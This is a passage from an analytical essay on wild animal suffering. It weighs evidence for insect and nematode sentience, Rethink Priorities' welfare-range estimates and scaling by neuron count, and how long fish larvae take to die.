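The Act does not cover insects, but evidence about them has grown quickly. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let 41 bumblebees choose between four feeders marked by colour. Two held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group. The researchers then heated the first pair to 55 °C. When all four feeders were equally sweet, the first pair's share of visits fell from half to 30% after the heating.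 The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more willing the bees were to use the hot ones. The bees also made fewer landings without feeding as they gained experience, a sign that they had learned to go by colour or position. So weighing sugar against heat used memory and took place in the brain.

The paper describes its result as consistent with pain but "not a formal proof". The statistical test for the trade-off was only just significant (*p* = 0.039), so an independent repeat would be valuable.

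The evidence on whether bees feel pain has grown but is still incomplete. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017) reported that injured honeybees, given a choice of sugar water with or without morphine, showed no special preference for the morphine. It also reported that nobody had yet seen a bee persistently groom an injury. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) then found that bumblebees groom an antenna after a 65 °C probe has touched it. Unlike lame chickens, injured bees have still not been shown to prefer a painkiller. That may be because morphine doesn't relieve pain in bees, or because the injured bees felt no pain.

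One experiment tested fruit flies with capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot. Ordinary flies eat it without trouble because they lack the receptor that makes capsaicin burn. Jang, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Drosophila pain sensitization and modulation unveiled by a novel pain model*, bred flies with the human receptor in their damage-detecting nerves, so that capsaicin switched those nerves on. When hungry, these flies sipped the food for about a second, ran away, rubbed and pulled at their mouthparts, and came back to try again. On a diet containing capsaicin, half died in about a day, apparently of starvation. Ibuprofen and the antidepressant trazodone each made them survive about six times as long, while three drugs that aren't painkillers made no difference.

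The human receptor only triggered the flies' reaction, so adding it doesn't make the reaction artificial. The weak point is inferring feeling from survival, because a drug that quiets nerve signals would help a fly eat whether or not the fly felt anything.

Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes extended this work to ants in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* (November 2026). They cut off or burned the end of one leg, or only handled the ant, and later put each ant on a plate that slowly heated up. Four days after the injury, ants with an amputation sped up at 36 °C and uninjured ants at 38 °C. Lasting sensitivity of this kind is a mark of chronic pain in mammals. Burned ants sped up only at 40 °C, but by another measure they too became active at a lower temperature than uninjured ants.

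Adamo thinks that insects probably don't feel pain. In people, pain arises when a network connects the sensation of damage with emotion, memory and thought. Insects process damage signals in two brain regions, the mushroom bodies and the central complex, which have no direct connections to each other and few outgoing nerve cells. A honeybee's mushroom bodies may contain 170,000 nerve cells but only a few hundred that carry signals out. Feeling pain would also require extra nerve cells, and insects might gain little from it, because simple circuits can produce adaptive behaviour without it. Some insects walk on damaged legs or keep feeding while another animal eats them. Injured cockroaches and Mormon crickets will eat their own entrails.

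The philosopher Bob Fischer, who used to argue against insect pain more often than for it, now answers much of this in Asterisk's *The case for insect consciousness*. He notes that the full wiring map of the fruit fly's brain shows it to be more integrated than researchers had thought. He also notes that people who cite male mantises mating while being eaten tend to forget how fiercely many males fight to escape. The map weakens Adamo's anatomical argument more than her argument from behaviour. An animal that eats its own gut is at least not in pain the way a mammal would be, though it could still feel other injuries.

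In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Gibbons, Crump and colleagues applied Birch's eight criteria to six orders of insects. Adult flies and cockroaches met six, which is strong evidence of pain under his framework. Adult bees, ants, moths and crickets met three or four, and beetles met fewer. The reviewers found no good evidence that any insect fails a criterion, but many insects have never been tested.

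### Larvae, mites and nematodes

Most insects that hatch die before adulthood, so the evidence about larvae matters a lot to any estimate of total suffering. In the same review, young flies, young cockroaches and last-stage caterpillars met three or four criteria. Fruit fly larvae roll like a corkscrew when something burns them. After ultraviolet light damages their skin, they roll at lower temperatures, and this change depends on a protein active mainly in the brain, so it is more than a local reflex. Few researchers have studied other young insects.

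Mites and springtails are by far the most common land arthropods, but there is almost no evidence about whether they can suffer, so we can only reason from their relatives. Mites are arachnids, and Eisner and Camazine (1983) found that orb-weaving spiders shed a leg injected with bee or wasp venom, and that the venom ingredients that trigger this also hurt people. Springtails are close relatives of insects, but an ant that learns and navigates is a poor guide to an animal that grazes on fungus in the dark. Neither mites nor springtails have been given the tests that bees and flies have passed. The claim that ten quintillion arthropods suffer therefore relies on experiments with groups that make up less than 5% of them.

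Nematodes are better studied because one species, *C. elegans*, is a standard laboratory animal. It will cross a barrier of copper ions, which it normally avoids, to reach an attractive smell. Shinkai and colleagues traced this trade-off to particular molecules in a single pair of nerve cells. These findings are slight evidence that nematodes are sentient, but a strong reason not to treat any trade-off as proof of sentience.

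Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that having experiences depends on the brain building a model of the animal's own body moving through space, as the vertebrate midbrain and the insect central complex seem to do. On their view, insects have experiences and nematodes don't.

### Published positions and probabilities

In April 2024, Birch, Jeff Sebo and the philosopher Kristin Andrews launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness after discussions with 39 scholars. According to the text Andrews gives in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, the signatories see "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds. They see "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including "at minimum" octopuses and their relatives, decapod crustaceans and insects. They think it is irresponsible to ignore such a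 possibility in decisions that affect the animal. Andrews stresses that the signatories did not conclude that insects are conscious. The wording also concerns experience in general, which is slightly different from pain.

Birch calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility and is rich enough to show what precautions would help. He avoids putting a number on that possibility.

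Adelstein is about 80% confident that fish feel pain and about 60% confident that insects and other arthropods mostly do. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, got lower figures from a formal model, which Duffy sets out in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*. The "prior" is the model's estimate before it included the evidence on each species.

| Animal | Prior (mean) | Probability of sentience (mean) | Median |
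|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Salmon | 43% | 45% | 33% |
| Crab | 43% | 43% | 31% |
| Bee | 45% | 47% | 42% |
| Ant | 33% | 30% | 23% |
| Spider | 32% | 26% | 21% |
| Silkworm | 11% | 8.2% | 3.9% |
| *C. elegans* (nematode) | 7.8% | 6.8% | 0.4% |

The priors come from three researchers who wrote down their own estimates in 2019. The model then scores each species on traits that suggest sentience, and scores the unconscious processes of the human mind on the same traits. It adjusts the prior roughly like this:

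new probability ≈ prior × (animal's score ÷ score of unconscious human processes)^(1/4)

An animal with twice the score of unconscious human processes therefore gets a probability only 19% higher than its prior. The exponent of one quarter, which Duffy calls somewhat arbitrary, keeps every result close to its prior, so the table mostly reflects three people's opinions.

Some rows rest on opinions about a different animal. The three researchers hadn't assessed salmon, so Duffy gave salmon the prior for crabs. The two rows nearly match for that reason, and I'd trust Adelstein's 80% for fish more than Duffy's 45%. She also gave silkworms the prior for earthworms, so the much-quoted 8.2% can't serve as an estimate for insect larvae in general. The model counted unstudied traits as absent, which lowers the figures for little-studied animals. For nematodes, the mean is seventeen times the median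 because a few simulations with high probabilities pull it up. The model doesn't cover mites, springtails or copepods.

### Where to stop counting

Each step down the scale adds far more animals than all the steps above it. This table gives running totals of the standing populations from the last section.

| Last group to count as sentient | Wild animals alive at one time |
|---|---|
| Mammals and birds | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
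| Reptiles and amphibians | 3 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Fish | 10¹⁵ |
| Insects and the larger soil arthropods | up to 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Mites and springtails | 10¹⁹ |
| Copepods and other marine arthropods | 10²⁰ |
| Soil nematodes | 5.5 × 10²⁰ |

"Wild animals" can thus mean 130 billion creatures or 550 quintillion, about four billion times as many. The groups named in the New York Declaration add up to less than a thousandth of the bottom row, unless wild shrimp and crabs are far more numerous than insects. Someone who counts every animal with at least a 5% chance of sentience will include nematodes, which make up four-fifths of the total, if they use Duffy's mean estimate, but will exclude them if they use her median.

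For the ranking, though, the important question is whether fish count. Wild animals only modestly outnumber livestock if we count just mammals and birds, but adding fish makes the ratio thousands to one, even when farmed fish, shrimp and insects are included. Counting simpler animals as well widens a gap that is already large, and it affects which wild animals matter most and what helping them would involve.

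Henry Howard's question to Adelstein, why stop at insects, is really two objections. One is that Adelstein gives no reason for leaving out mites or worms. The other is that once small animals count, every moral effort in human history looks trivial beside the welfare of insects, and most people can see that a line of thought ending there has gone wrong. In the discussion under Bentham's Bulldog's essay, Pete Rowlett replied to the first that insects show several signs of sentience, such as nursing wounds and weighing pain against reward, and he guessed that the other animals lack some of them. Nobody has looked at most of those animals, so this is a poor reason to exclude them. If the line falls where the experiments stop, it traces which species are convenient to keep in a laboratory. (Krill are an odd case. They look and live much like shrimp, but they aren't decapods, so they fall outside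 the groups that the Declaration names.)

The objection from absurdity is weaker than it looks. How many animals can suffer is a factual question, and disliking an answer is not evidence that it is false. Rowlett adds that past moral efforts would look trivial only if people could help insects.

A theory of sentience could supply a better place to draw the line. Barron and Klein's would put it between insects and nematodes. In the comments on Fischer (2025), *Caring about Bugs Isn't Weird*, Fischer cites their more recent work when he says that some insects may differ importantly from nematodes. But a theory with less than a 50% chance of being right can't settle where the line belongs. Some people prefer to draw no line and to weight each animal by its probability of sentience, which gives very small probabilities a lot of influence. In the same comments, Grilo wonders whether his own weighting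 implies giving priority to microorganisms, since soil holds about 600 million bacteria and archaea for every nematode.

Birch argues that the mere possibility that bacteria suffer shouldn't guide anyone's actions. He compares it to a claim that antibacterial soap causes unbearable pain on Tuesdays and is harmless on Wednesdays. We can't disprove that claim, but there is no evidence for choosing one day over the other. Bacteria do detect and avoid harmful chemicals, as Adamo notes, but a severed spinal cord can respond to harm in a similar way. Nematodes are a harder case, because they have passed at least one of the tests that people accept as evidence for bees.

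## Comparing how intensely different species suffer

A nematode that crosses a copper barrier to reach food may feel something, but its behaviour doesn't show how much. The usual measure is the welfare range, which is the difference between the best and the worst that members of a species can feel at a given moment, as a fraction of the same difference in humans. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* suggests that the best for a pig might be full health on a farm sanctuary and the worst a botched slaughter.

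A welfare range measures intensity at one time. How much an animal suffers over its life also depends on how long it lives and how much of that time it spends near the bottom of its range. So if chickens have a range of 0.33 relative to humans, it doesn't follow that a chicken suffers a third as much as a person over its life, or that three chickens are worth one person.

The range alone also doesn't determine how bad the worst pain is. Suppose human feelings run from −50 to +50 and a chicken's from −5 to +5. The chicken's range is a tenth of the human range, and its worst pain is a tenth as intense as a person's. If the chicken's feelings ran from −9 to +1 instead, its range would be the same, but its worst pain would be 18% as intense as a person's. If human feelings also ran from −10 to +90, the chicken's worst pain would be 90% as intense. To turn ranges into suffering, people therefore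 usually assume that the worst feeling is as far below neutral as the best is above it. A ranking by total suffering depends heavily on this assumption because it uses only the part of the scale below neutral.

### From a list of traits to a number

In 2023 Rethink Priorities published welfare ranges for 11 farmed species, from pigs to silkworms, after a project led by Bob Fischer. The project assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant feelings make a life go well or badly. That assumption is fairly easy to accept for someone who wants to rank suffering, and Rethink Priorities thinks rejecting it would lower the animals' figures by about two-thirds at most.

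Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the team asked what feelings are for. Feelings might help an animal judge how much something matters, compare unlike options on one scale, or learn. If so, animals with richer mental representations, more complex decisions and more varied emotions might have more intense feelings. The team listed about 90 traits that could indicate these characteristics, such as avoiding a food that once made the animal ill, caring for young, or dropping a learned habit when it stops paying off. It then searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species.

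Duffy describes how the team turned the results into numbers.

1. Reviewers judged each trait "likely no", "lean no", "lean yes" or "likely yes" for a species. Each judgement stands for a quarter of the scale from 0 to 1, so "likely yes" means a probability between 75% and 100%. "Unknown" counts as zero.
2. A computer picked a probability at random within the band and then decided by a weighted coin flip whether the animal had the trait. It did this for every trait, 10,000 times over.
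3. In each run it added up the animal's traits, with five times the usual weight for traits that the team was confident about. It divided the result by the score of a human, whom the team assumed to have every trait.
4. It adjusted the result for the speed of experience. Some animals can see a light flicker at rates that look steady to people, and may pack more experience into a second. The team gave this a 28% chance of mattering.
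5. It multiplied the result by the animal's probability of sentience in that run.

Eight models used these scores in different ways. If an animal has five of ten traits in one run, a model that adds traits gives it a range of 0.5, while one that cubes that result gives 0.125. Another model divides the traits linked to feeling by those linked to thinking, on the theory that thought dilutes feeling. An animal with five of ten feeling traits but only two of ten thinking traits would score 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 on that model, against 1 for a human. A ninth model used the number of nerve cells instead of traits. The team gave all nine equal weight and pooled the results.

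The pooled ranges are extremely wide. For pigs, the middle 90% of results runs from 0.005 to 1.031. Most of that width comes from disagreement between the models, not measurement error. The low end comes from the neuron-count model, and without that model it rises to about 0.2. The high end comes from the model in which thinking makes feelings less intense.

Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders and states its actual views more loosely. If these animals are sentient and hedonism is true, it is 65% confident that the vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of the human range, and 60% confident that the invertebrates are within a factor of a hundred of the vertebrates. If both estimates are right, a sentient shrimp or fly could have a welfare range as small as a thousandth of a person's.

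Most of the traits the method uses indicate how complex an animal's mind is, but under hedonism only the strength of its feelings matters. The team suspects that human abilities mainly add variety to feelings and have little effect on their strength. The number of studies on each species also affects the results. Bees score higher than salmon (0.071 to 0.056), which the team finds implausible, but it kept the result because it had no principled way to change it.

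Critics also say that the method can hardly produce a very small number. In the comments on Grilo's *Debate* (2025), Nick Laing argued that an animal with any pain-avoiding behaviour is bound to get a fairly high range. Fischer replied that it depends on the model and the probability of sentience. Take an animal that is likely to have five simple traits out of 80. On the adding models its range, if it is sentient, is

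0.875 × 5 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.055

With a 0.5% chance of sentience, that falls to 0.00027. Laing answered that the team's own estimate of the chance that nematodes are sentient was 6.8%, which gives 0.0037. The exchange mostly supports Laing. Before the discount for sentience, the factor for an animal with a few hundred nerve cells is only about 18 times lower than a human's, and most of the difference between Fischer's two factors and Laing's comes from a guess about sentience.

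### The 2023 figures and the book's

Fischer and his colleagues revised the estimates in *Weighing animal welfare* (2024), published by Oxford University Press. Although Fischer says in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method stayed the same, the numbers changed. In a comparison that Grilo posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, some estimates rose sharply, with black soldier flies up more than fivefold and shrimp almost ninefold.

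Much of that comes from comparing different kinds of average. The widely quoted 2023 figures are medians, while Grilo took means from the book. Duffy also calculated means in 2023, and these make a fairer comparison.

| Species | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Book mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.484 | 0.44 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.326 | 0.40 |
| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.349 | 0.27 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.24 |
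| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0.19 | 0.27 or 0.08 (see below) |
| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0.018 | Left out |

The mean estimates rose by about 70% for flies and 40% for carp, but fell for pigs and octopuses. Fischer had recommended the medians as placeholders because a few extreme results can shift the means. But calculating an expected total requires the mean, as with the birds, and for small animals the choice between mean and median makes a large difference.

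The shrimp figure of 0.27 in Grilo's list is probably a mistake. Another forum writer, citing page 233 of the book, reports a mean of 0.08 and a median of 0.05. The lower mean is more plausible. According to a comment on *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, the book gives shrimp a 40% probability of sentience. A sentience-adjusted range of 0.27 would then give a sentient shrimp a range of 0.27 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.68, well above the 0.48 or so for a sentient pig if pigs are over 90% likely to be sentient. A figure of 0.08 would give a sentient shrimp a range of 0.2, which more plausibly puts shrimp below pigs. Grilo's list also has 0.27 for octopuses, so the number may have been copied into the shrimp row by mistake.

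If 0.08 is right, the average estimate for shrimp fell by more than half between the two versions, and the ninefold rise never happened.

The remaining changes come from the choice of models and from new probabilities of sentience. The book replaced the nine equally weighted models with three. It gives 60% of the weight to a simple additive model, 30% to a model based on the nervous system, and 10% to an "equality" model, which assigns every sentient animal the full human range. The 2023 team had left out the equality model because critics could accuse them of biasing the results in favour of animals. The estimates for shrimp and octopuses probably fell because the book dropped the model in which thought makes feeling less intense, which had given them some of their highest results.

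The equality model also keeps any sentient animal's range from falling below 0.1, however simple the animal, because it has a tenth of the weight and gives every sentient animal a range of 1. If the book's probability of sentience for black soldier flies is close to Duffy's 29%, this model accounts for about 0.029 of their 0.073.

### Animals the method was never meant for

None of the published welfare ranges covers mites, springtails, copepods or nematodes, which are the most common wild animals. The simplest animals Fischer had in mind were adult bees and flies. According to Duffy, he included silkworms, which are caterpillars, to see what the models would imply, though he didn't really believe the models applied to them. The book drops larvae.

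Grilo has extended the figures to soil animals anyway, and he asks what makes a silkworm so different from a nematode when Duffy's model gives them similar probabilities of sentience. Fischer answers that his team built the models for animals with good evidence of sentience. He supports using the models "with trepidation" for any animal that passes some threshold of plausibility, because there is nothing better. Duffy adds that they were unsuited to organisms without a complex brain, and she no longer stands by the 6.8% for nematodes. She says it came largely from her off-the-cuff reading of one colleague's "probably no" as 10% to 35%, while the other two had given less than 1% or 2%. She now thinks the right figure is much closer to zero.

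That deals with nematodes better than with mites. Michael St Jules, another commenter, would tentatively give mites and springtails about the same ranges and probabilities of sentience as farmed insect larvae. On that view, anyone who worries about farmed larvae also has to worry about soil arthropods. Fischer's warning means that no estimate exists for these animals. It doesn't justify counting them as zero, as people often do when a species is missing from a table.

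### Neurons, metabolism and equal ranges

The main alternatives to scoring traits all pick a measurable quantity and raise it to a power:

welfare range = (animal's quantity ÷ human quantity)^*k*

The quantity can be the number of neurons, the nerve cells that process information, or the metabolic rate, the energy an animal uses per second. The exponent *k* sets how steeply intensity falls as animals get smaller. With *k* = 1, an animal with a tenth of the neurons has a tenth of the range. With *k* = 0.5, an animal with a hundredth of the neurons has a tenth of the range. With *k* = 0, every sentient animal has the same range as a human.

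*Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* calculates that a person has 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, 86 billion compared with about 220 million. The chicken's count is therefore 0.0026 of the person's, and the square root of that ratio is 0.05.

A nematode has about 300 neurons to a human's 86 billion, a ratio of 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. Its metabolic rate has to be estimated from its weight, using the rule that metabolic rate across animals rises roughly with body weight to the power of ¾. A nematode of a millionth of a gram weighs 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ as much as a 70-kilogram person, which gives a metabolic rate 7 × 10⁻⁹ times the person's. Cold-blooded animals use perhaps a tenth as much energy as warm-blooded ones of the same size, so a fair guess is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same rule gives 0.07 for a two-kilogram chicken.

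| Method | Chicken | Nematode |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges (*k* = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Neurons, *k* = 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.025 |
| Neurons, *k* = 0.5 | 0.05 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Metabolic rate, *k* = 0.5 | 0.26 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Neurons, *k* = 1 | 0.0026 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Metabolic rate, *k* = 1 | 0.07 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Neurons, *k* = 2 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The chicken's values in the top and bottom rows differ by about five orders of magnitude, and the nematode's by about seventeen. An insect with 350,000 neurons falls between the two, at about 0.09 with *k* = 0.19, 0.002 with *k* = 0.5 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with *k* = 1. For the nematode, changing the exponent from 0.5 to 1 matters far more than replacing neuron number with metabolic rate. This is because both measures rise with body size in roughly regular ways so, as Grilo points out, a power of one can usually be rewritten as a different power of the other.

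The exponent of 0.19 comes from Grilo, who found that neuron ratios raised to that power reproduce the book's welfare ranges fairly well, explaining 79% of their variation. With that exponent, an animal needs about 180,000 times as many neurons as another to have ten times the welfare range. But the fit doesn't independently support the book, because it only restates the book's figures in terms of neurons. It also relies on a handful of species that differ in almost every way, so many other quantities would fit about as well.

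In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver grants that researchers can measure neuron counts, that the counts correlate with some mental abilities, and that using them is better than ignoring animals. But he doubts that they show how intensely an animal suffers. *Reasons to be skeptical of Rethink Priorities* gives two reasons to agree with him. Many neurons may serve only tasks such as arithmetic, and neurons differ considerably in size, firing rate and number of connections. African elephants illustrate the first reason, since they have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as people, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Few people would conclude that an elephant's pain is three times as intense as ours.

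Others think the plain count is too generous to small animals. A commenter under *Yes shrimp matter* argues that joining two networks of neurons creates more complexity than the two had separately, so a brain a million times larger should have more than a million times the consciousness. This would put *k* above 1. The argument assumes that consciousness depends on how much information a system integrates. Even if that is right, a more conscious mind could perceive more without feeling more intense pain.

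At the other extreme, Višak's *Capacity for Welfare across Species* (2022) argues that different species have equal welfare ranges. One reason to take this seriously is that pain and pleasure help every animal rank its options, from being eaten to finding a mate, so each species might use the whole scale. But ranking requires only an order, so an animal can prefer a mild pain to a slightly worse one without either being close to agony. Fischer's book has a chapter on why Višak's arguments fail, although, as we saw, its estimates still give equality a tenth of the weight.

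### Could simple animals suffer more?

Some writers go further and suggest that a simple animal's pain might be worse than ours. One proposed reason is that pain may fill a small mind completely. A person with a broken arm can still listen to a friend or think about dinner, but a fish may have nothing else to attend to. This is the idea behind the model in which thought dilutes feeling.

But a pain can fill a mind without being intense, just as a faint hum can be the only sound in a quiet room. The model also has a strange consequence. An animal's range goes up whenever it loses a thinking trait, so a creature with one pain response and no thoughts would score higher than any human who has lived. Still, a pain that leaves no room for anything else may well be worse for the animal than the same pain with distractions, which is a reason to raise a fish's figure somewhat, whatever its starting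 value.

People may be able to damp pain in ways that animals can't. A dental patient knows that the drilling will stop in a minute, whereas a dog that sees its owner pack a suitcase can't be told that it's only for the weekend. But understanding can also make suffering worse, as when people dread an operation for weeks, lie awake over a diagnosis or take pain as a sign that they are dying. Even simple animals have some control over their responses to harm. The bumblebees that put up with hot feeders for sweeter sugar adjusted their response inside the brain, whether or not they felt anything.

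The third argument comes from learning. In 2011 Richard Dawkins suggested that a less intelligent animal might need a stronger jolt of pain to learn a lesson that a clever one picks up from a mild one. The trouble is that the size of a signal and the size of its effect can vary separately. In simple models of learning,

change in behaviour = learning rate × strength of signal

Doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the pain signal. Evolution could therefore make a slow learner careful either by strengthening its pain or by making its nervous system respond more to weak pain, and we can't tell which from the animal's behaviour. The trait scores have the same problem, since an animal that learns fast may have weak feelings or strong ones.

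These arguments don't settle whether simple animals have large or small welfare ranges. In a discussion under *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point* in April 2026, Derek Shiller argued that without a theory of how neurons produce welfare, it is unreasonable to be confident that simpler brains have much smaller ranges. Jim Buhler agreed, but added that for the same reason nobody knows whether a simple animal's range is large enough to matter. Shiller is right that confidence in a tiny number is unjustified, but even a modest chance of a large range can greatly increase an expected total. Someone who gives a sentient nematode a 10% chance of the full human range and a 90% chance of almost nothing gets an expected range of about a tenth of the human range, almost all of it from the 10% chance.

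### Counting sentience once

The figures from 2023 and from the book are sentience-adjusted welfare ranges, so they already include the probability that the species is sentient. People sometimes multiply them by that probability again, which makes the result too low. A black soldier fly has a 2023 mean of 0.044 and a 29% probability of sentience, so multiplying again gives less than a third of the correct figure. A silkworm has an 8.2% probability of sentience, so the same mistake gives about a twelfth of the correct figure.

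The opposite mistake is to leave out the discount. Equal ranges and neuron or metabolic ratios apply only if the animal is sentient, so they still need to be multiplied by the probability that it is. The row with *k* = 0.19 is an exception, because Grilo fitted it to figures that were already adjusted.

To adjust a mean welfare range for a different probability of sentience, one divides by the old probability and multiplies by the new one. Carp had a 2023 mean of 0.175 and a 45% probability of sentience, so a sentient carp has a range of about 0.175 ÷ 0.45 = 0.39. With Adelstein's 80% for fish, the adjusted range becomes 0.39 × 0.8 = 0.31. The method is approximate because the simulation multiplied the probability of sentience by the range separately in each run. It works only with means, since dividing one median by another can give meaningless results.

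The mistake is harder to spot when methods are combined. Grilo prefers the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the neuron ratio and Rethink Priorities' adjusted range. This lowers the figure for chickens from 0.332 to 0.029, for shrimp from 0.031 to 0.00017, and for nematodes to about 6 × 10⁻⁶. But the adjusted range includes the probability of sentience, so the square root applies to that too, and a 6.8% chance counts as 26% (√0.068 ≈ 0.26). Taking the geometric mean of the neuron ratio and the unadjusted range, then multiplying by the probability of sentience, avoids this.

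## Estimating how much suffering a wild life contains

To estimate an animal's suffering from its welfare range, one needs to know what happens to the animal and for how long. Most animals that hatch in the wild die within days or weeks, so estimates of their suffering depend heavily on what those deaths are like.

### The arithmetic of a stable population

Suppose a pair of fish leaves 100,000 young and the population stays the same size from one generation to the next. On average, two of the young survive to breed, replacing their parents, and the other 99,998 die before breeding.

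The same calculation applies to every species. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes a list of how many young a female might have in her lifetime: 20 for a lioness, 1,000 for a mouse, 20,000 for a trout and perhaps a hundred million for an oyster. Lions look after their cubs, but about nine in ten must die before breeding if the population is to stay the same size. *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* reports that 39% to 76% of wild red fox cubs die in their first year.

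The r-selection argument builds on this arithmetic. *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (Browning and Veit 2023) quotes a version by the philosopher Kyle Johannsen. He argues that most sentient animals belong to species that have very many young, and that most of those young live short lives filled with suffering. He concludes that most sentient animals may not have lives worth living.

The arithmetic shows that most young die before breeding, but it doesn't show that they felt anything, that they took long to die, or that dying hurt much. The deaths of an oyster's hundred million young and a lioness's eighteen lost cubs are equally certain, but they may differ in almost every other way.

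### When the young begin to feel

Many of the 99,998 die as eggs. Tomasik draws on a European Food Safety Authority report on when young animals need protection in laboratories. It suggests that a mammal becomes conscious only once it is born and breathing air. Birds may become conscious earlier, because a chick makes controlled movements and responds to sounds and touch three or four days before it hatches. For fish, amphibians, octopuses and crabs, the report sets the threshold at the point where the animal can feed itself.

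Fish larvae typically live on a yolk sac for a few days after hatching. Under the report's rule, they would not need protection during this time, but a young striped bass would once it starts hunting tiny crustaceans, within days of hatching. The rule is a precaution, and nobody has shown that feeling begins with the first meal.

Animal Ethics' *The development of sentience in juvenile animals* notes that small animals are usually more developed than large ones when they hatch or are born, which makes early sentience more likely. Bees and ants are exceptions because their larvae are helpless and depend on adults for food.

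Browning and Veit think that larvae with partly developed brains and sense organs may feel only dimly. They also give an evolutionary reason, which is that if a larva's survival is mostly luck, being able to suffer would do little to improve its chances, and a brain that can suffer takes a lot of energy to build. Their view is speculative, but so is the assumption that a larva feels as much as an adult of its species.

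### How long dying takes

Wildlife films mostly show predators killing large mammals. Tomasik's examples cover a much wider range.

| Cause of death | Typical victim | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Bite to the neck by a lioness | Gazelle | Almost instant |
| Constriction by a snake | Mouse | Unconscious in a minute or two |
| Suffocation by a lioness | Zebra | Five or six minutes |
| Capture in an Amazonian ant trap | Large insect | Up to 12 hours |
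| Salmonella infection | Bird | Sometimes sudden, often one to three days |
| Wasp larvae feeding inside the body | Caterpillar | Weeks |

Starvation and thirst also take days or longer to kill. They get less attention than predation, but they probably account for much more of the time that animals spend dying.

Animals in the grip of a predator may feel less pain than they appear to. The explorer David Livingstone recalled feeling dreamy when a lion seized him, and noticed his injuries only after he escaped. Browning and Veit cite experiments in which rats became less sensitive to pain after exposure to a cat, an effect that disappeared when researchers blocked the rats' natural opioids. They argue that pain would hinder an escape and is useful mainly afterwards, when it makes an animal rest and heal.

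Tomasik accepts that this sometimes happens, but says many victims go on struggling and screaming, and describes a video of a warthog that screams for about two and a half minutes as it suffocates. He adds that, by the same argument, brutal slaughter on farms would be excusable, though most animal-welfare scientists consider it extremely painful. Natural selection also gives no reason to expect dying to be less painful, because once an animal is certain to die, how much it suffers doesn't affect how many young it leaves.

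Even if shock numbs the victims of predators, it is unlikely to help an animal that is starving or ill. Browning and Veit suggest that slow deaths are usually less intense than quick ones, which seems right in general, but a day of moderate distress can involve more total suffering than a minute of agony.

### Working through the case of fish larvae

Fish are the most numerous vertebrates, and nearly all of them die as larvae. Adelstein has tried to estimate how much of their conscious life they spend dying. For each adult that breeds, he assumes 500,000 eggs, of which 10,000 hatch. Of those larvae, 1,000 become well developed. He gives the youngest larvae a 10% chance of being conscious, the well-developed ones 50% and adults 75%. An adult lives for a year, a young larva takes ten minutes to die, and a well-developed one takes a day. Weighting each stretch of time by the chance of consciousness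 gives:

- adult life: 365 days × 0.75 ≈ 274 days
- well-developed larvae dying: 1,000 × 1 day × 0.5 = 500 days
- young larvae dying: 10,000 × 10 minutes × 0.1 ≈ 7 days

So the time fish spend dying as larvae is about 1.85 times the time they spend living as adults. This ratio comes almost entirely from the guess that a thousand larvae each take a day to die and have even odds of being conscious. The table changes only how long the larvae take to die.

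| Assumption about larvae | Time spent dying per adult | As a share of adult life |
|---|---|---|
| All die in 10 seconds | 4 hours | 0.06% |
| All die in 10 minutes | 10 days | 4% |
| A quarter of the well-developed ones take a day, the rest 10 minutes | 135 days | 49% |
| All the well-developed ones take a day, the rest 10 minutes | 507 days | 185% |

The third row is probably the most realistic, since predators swallow many larvae quickly while others fail to catch food and starve. Biologists have found that many larvae are too small to suck in enough plankton when their yolk runs out.

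York (2024), in *Optimism about Wild Fish Welfare*, argues that wild fish are at least as likely to have neutral or positive welfare overall as negative. Adelstein replies that, by York's numbers, fish spend about a third as much time dying as they do living as adults.

Browning and Veit reach a hopeful answer with a different sum, adapted from the philosopher Oscar Horta. A pair of Atlantic cod produces two million eggs, of which 10% hatch, and each larva has 10% of an adult's sentience. If each suffers for ten seconds, that makes 200,000 seconds of adult-strength suffering, or 2.3 days. The two survivors live 16 years each, or 11,680 days between them. Score the larvae's suffering at 100 out of 100 and the adults' happiness at only 0.1. The happiness then comes to 1,168 points and the suffering to 231, a ratio of about five to one. (Browning and Veit put it at over eight to one, but their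 figures don't support that.)

This result also depends mostly on the assumption that each larva takes ten seconds to die. If each took 51 seconds, suffering would exceed happiness. If each took a day to starve at only a tenth of the maximum intensity, suffering would exceed happiness by about 170 to 1. Even then, raising the adults' happiness a hundredfold, to 10 out of 100, would leave suffering greater by nearly two to one.

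### Ng's model and its correction

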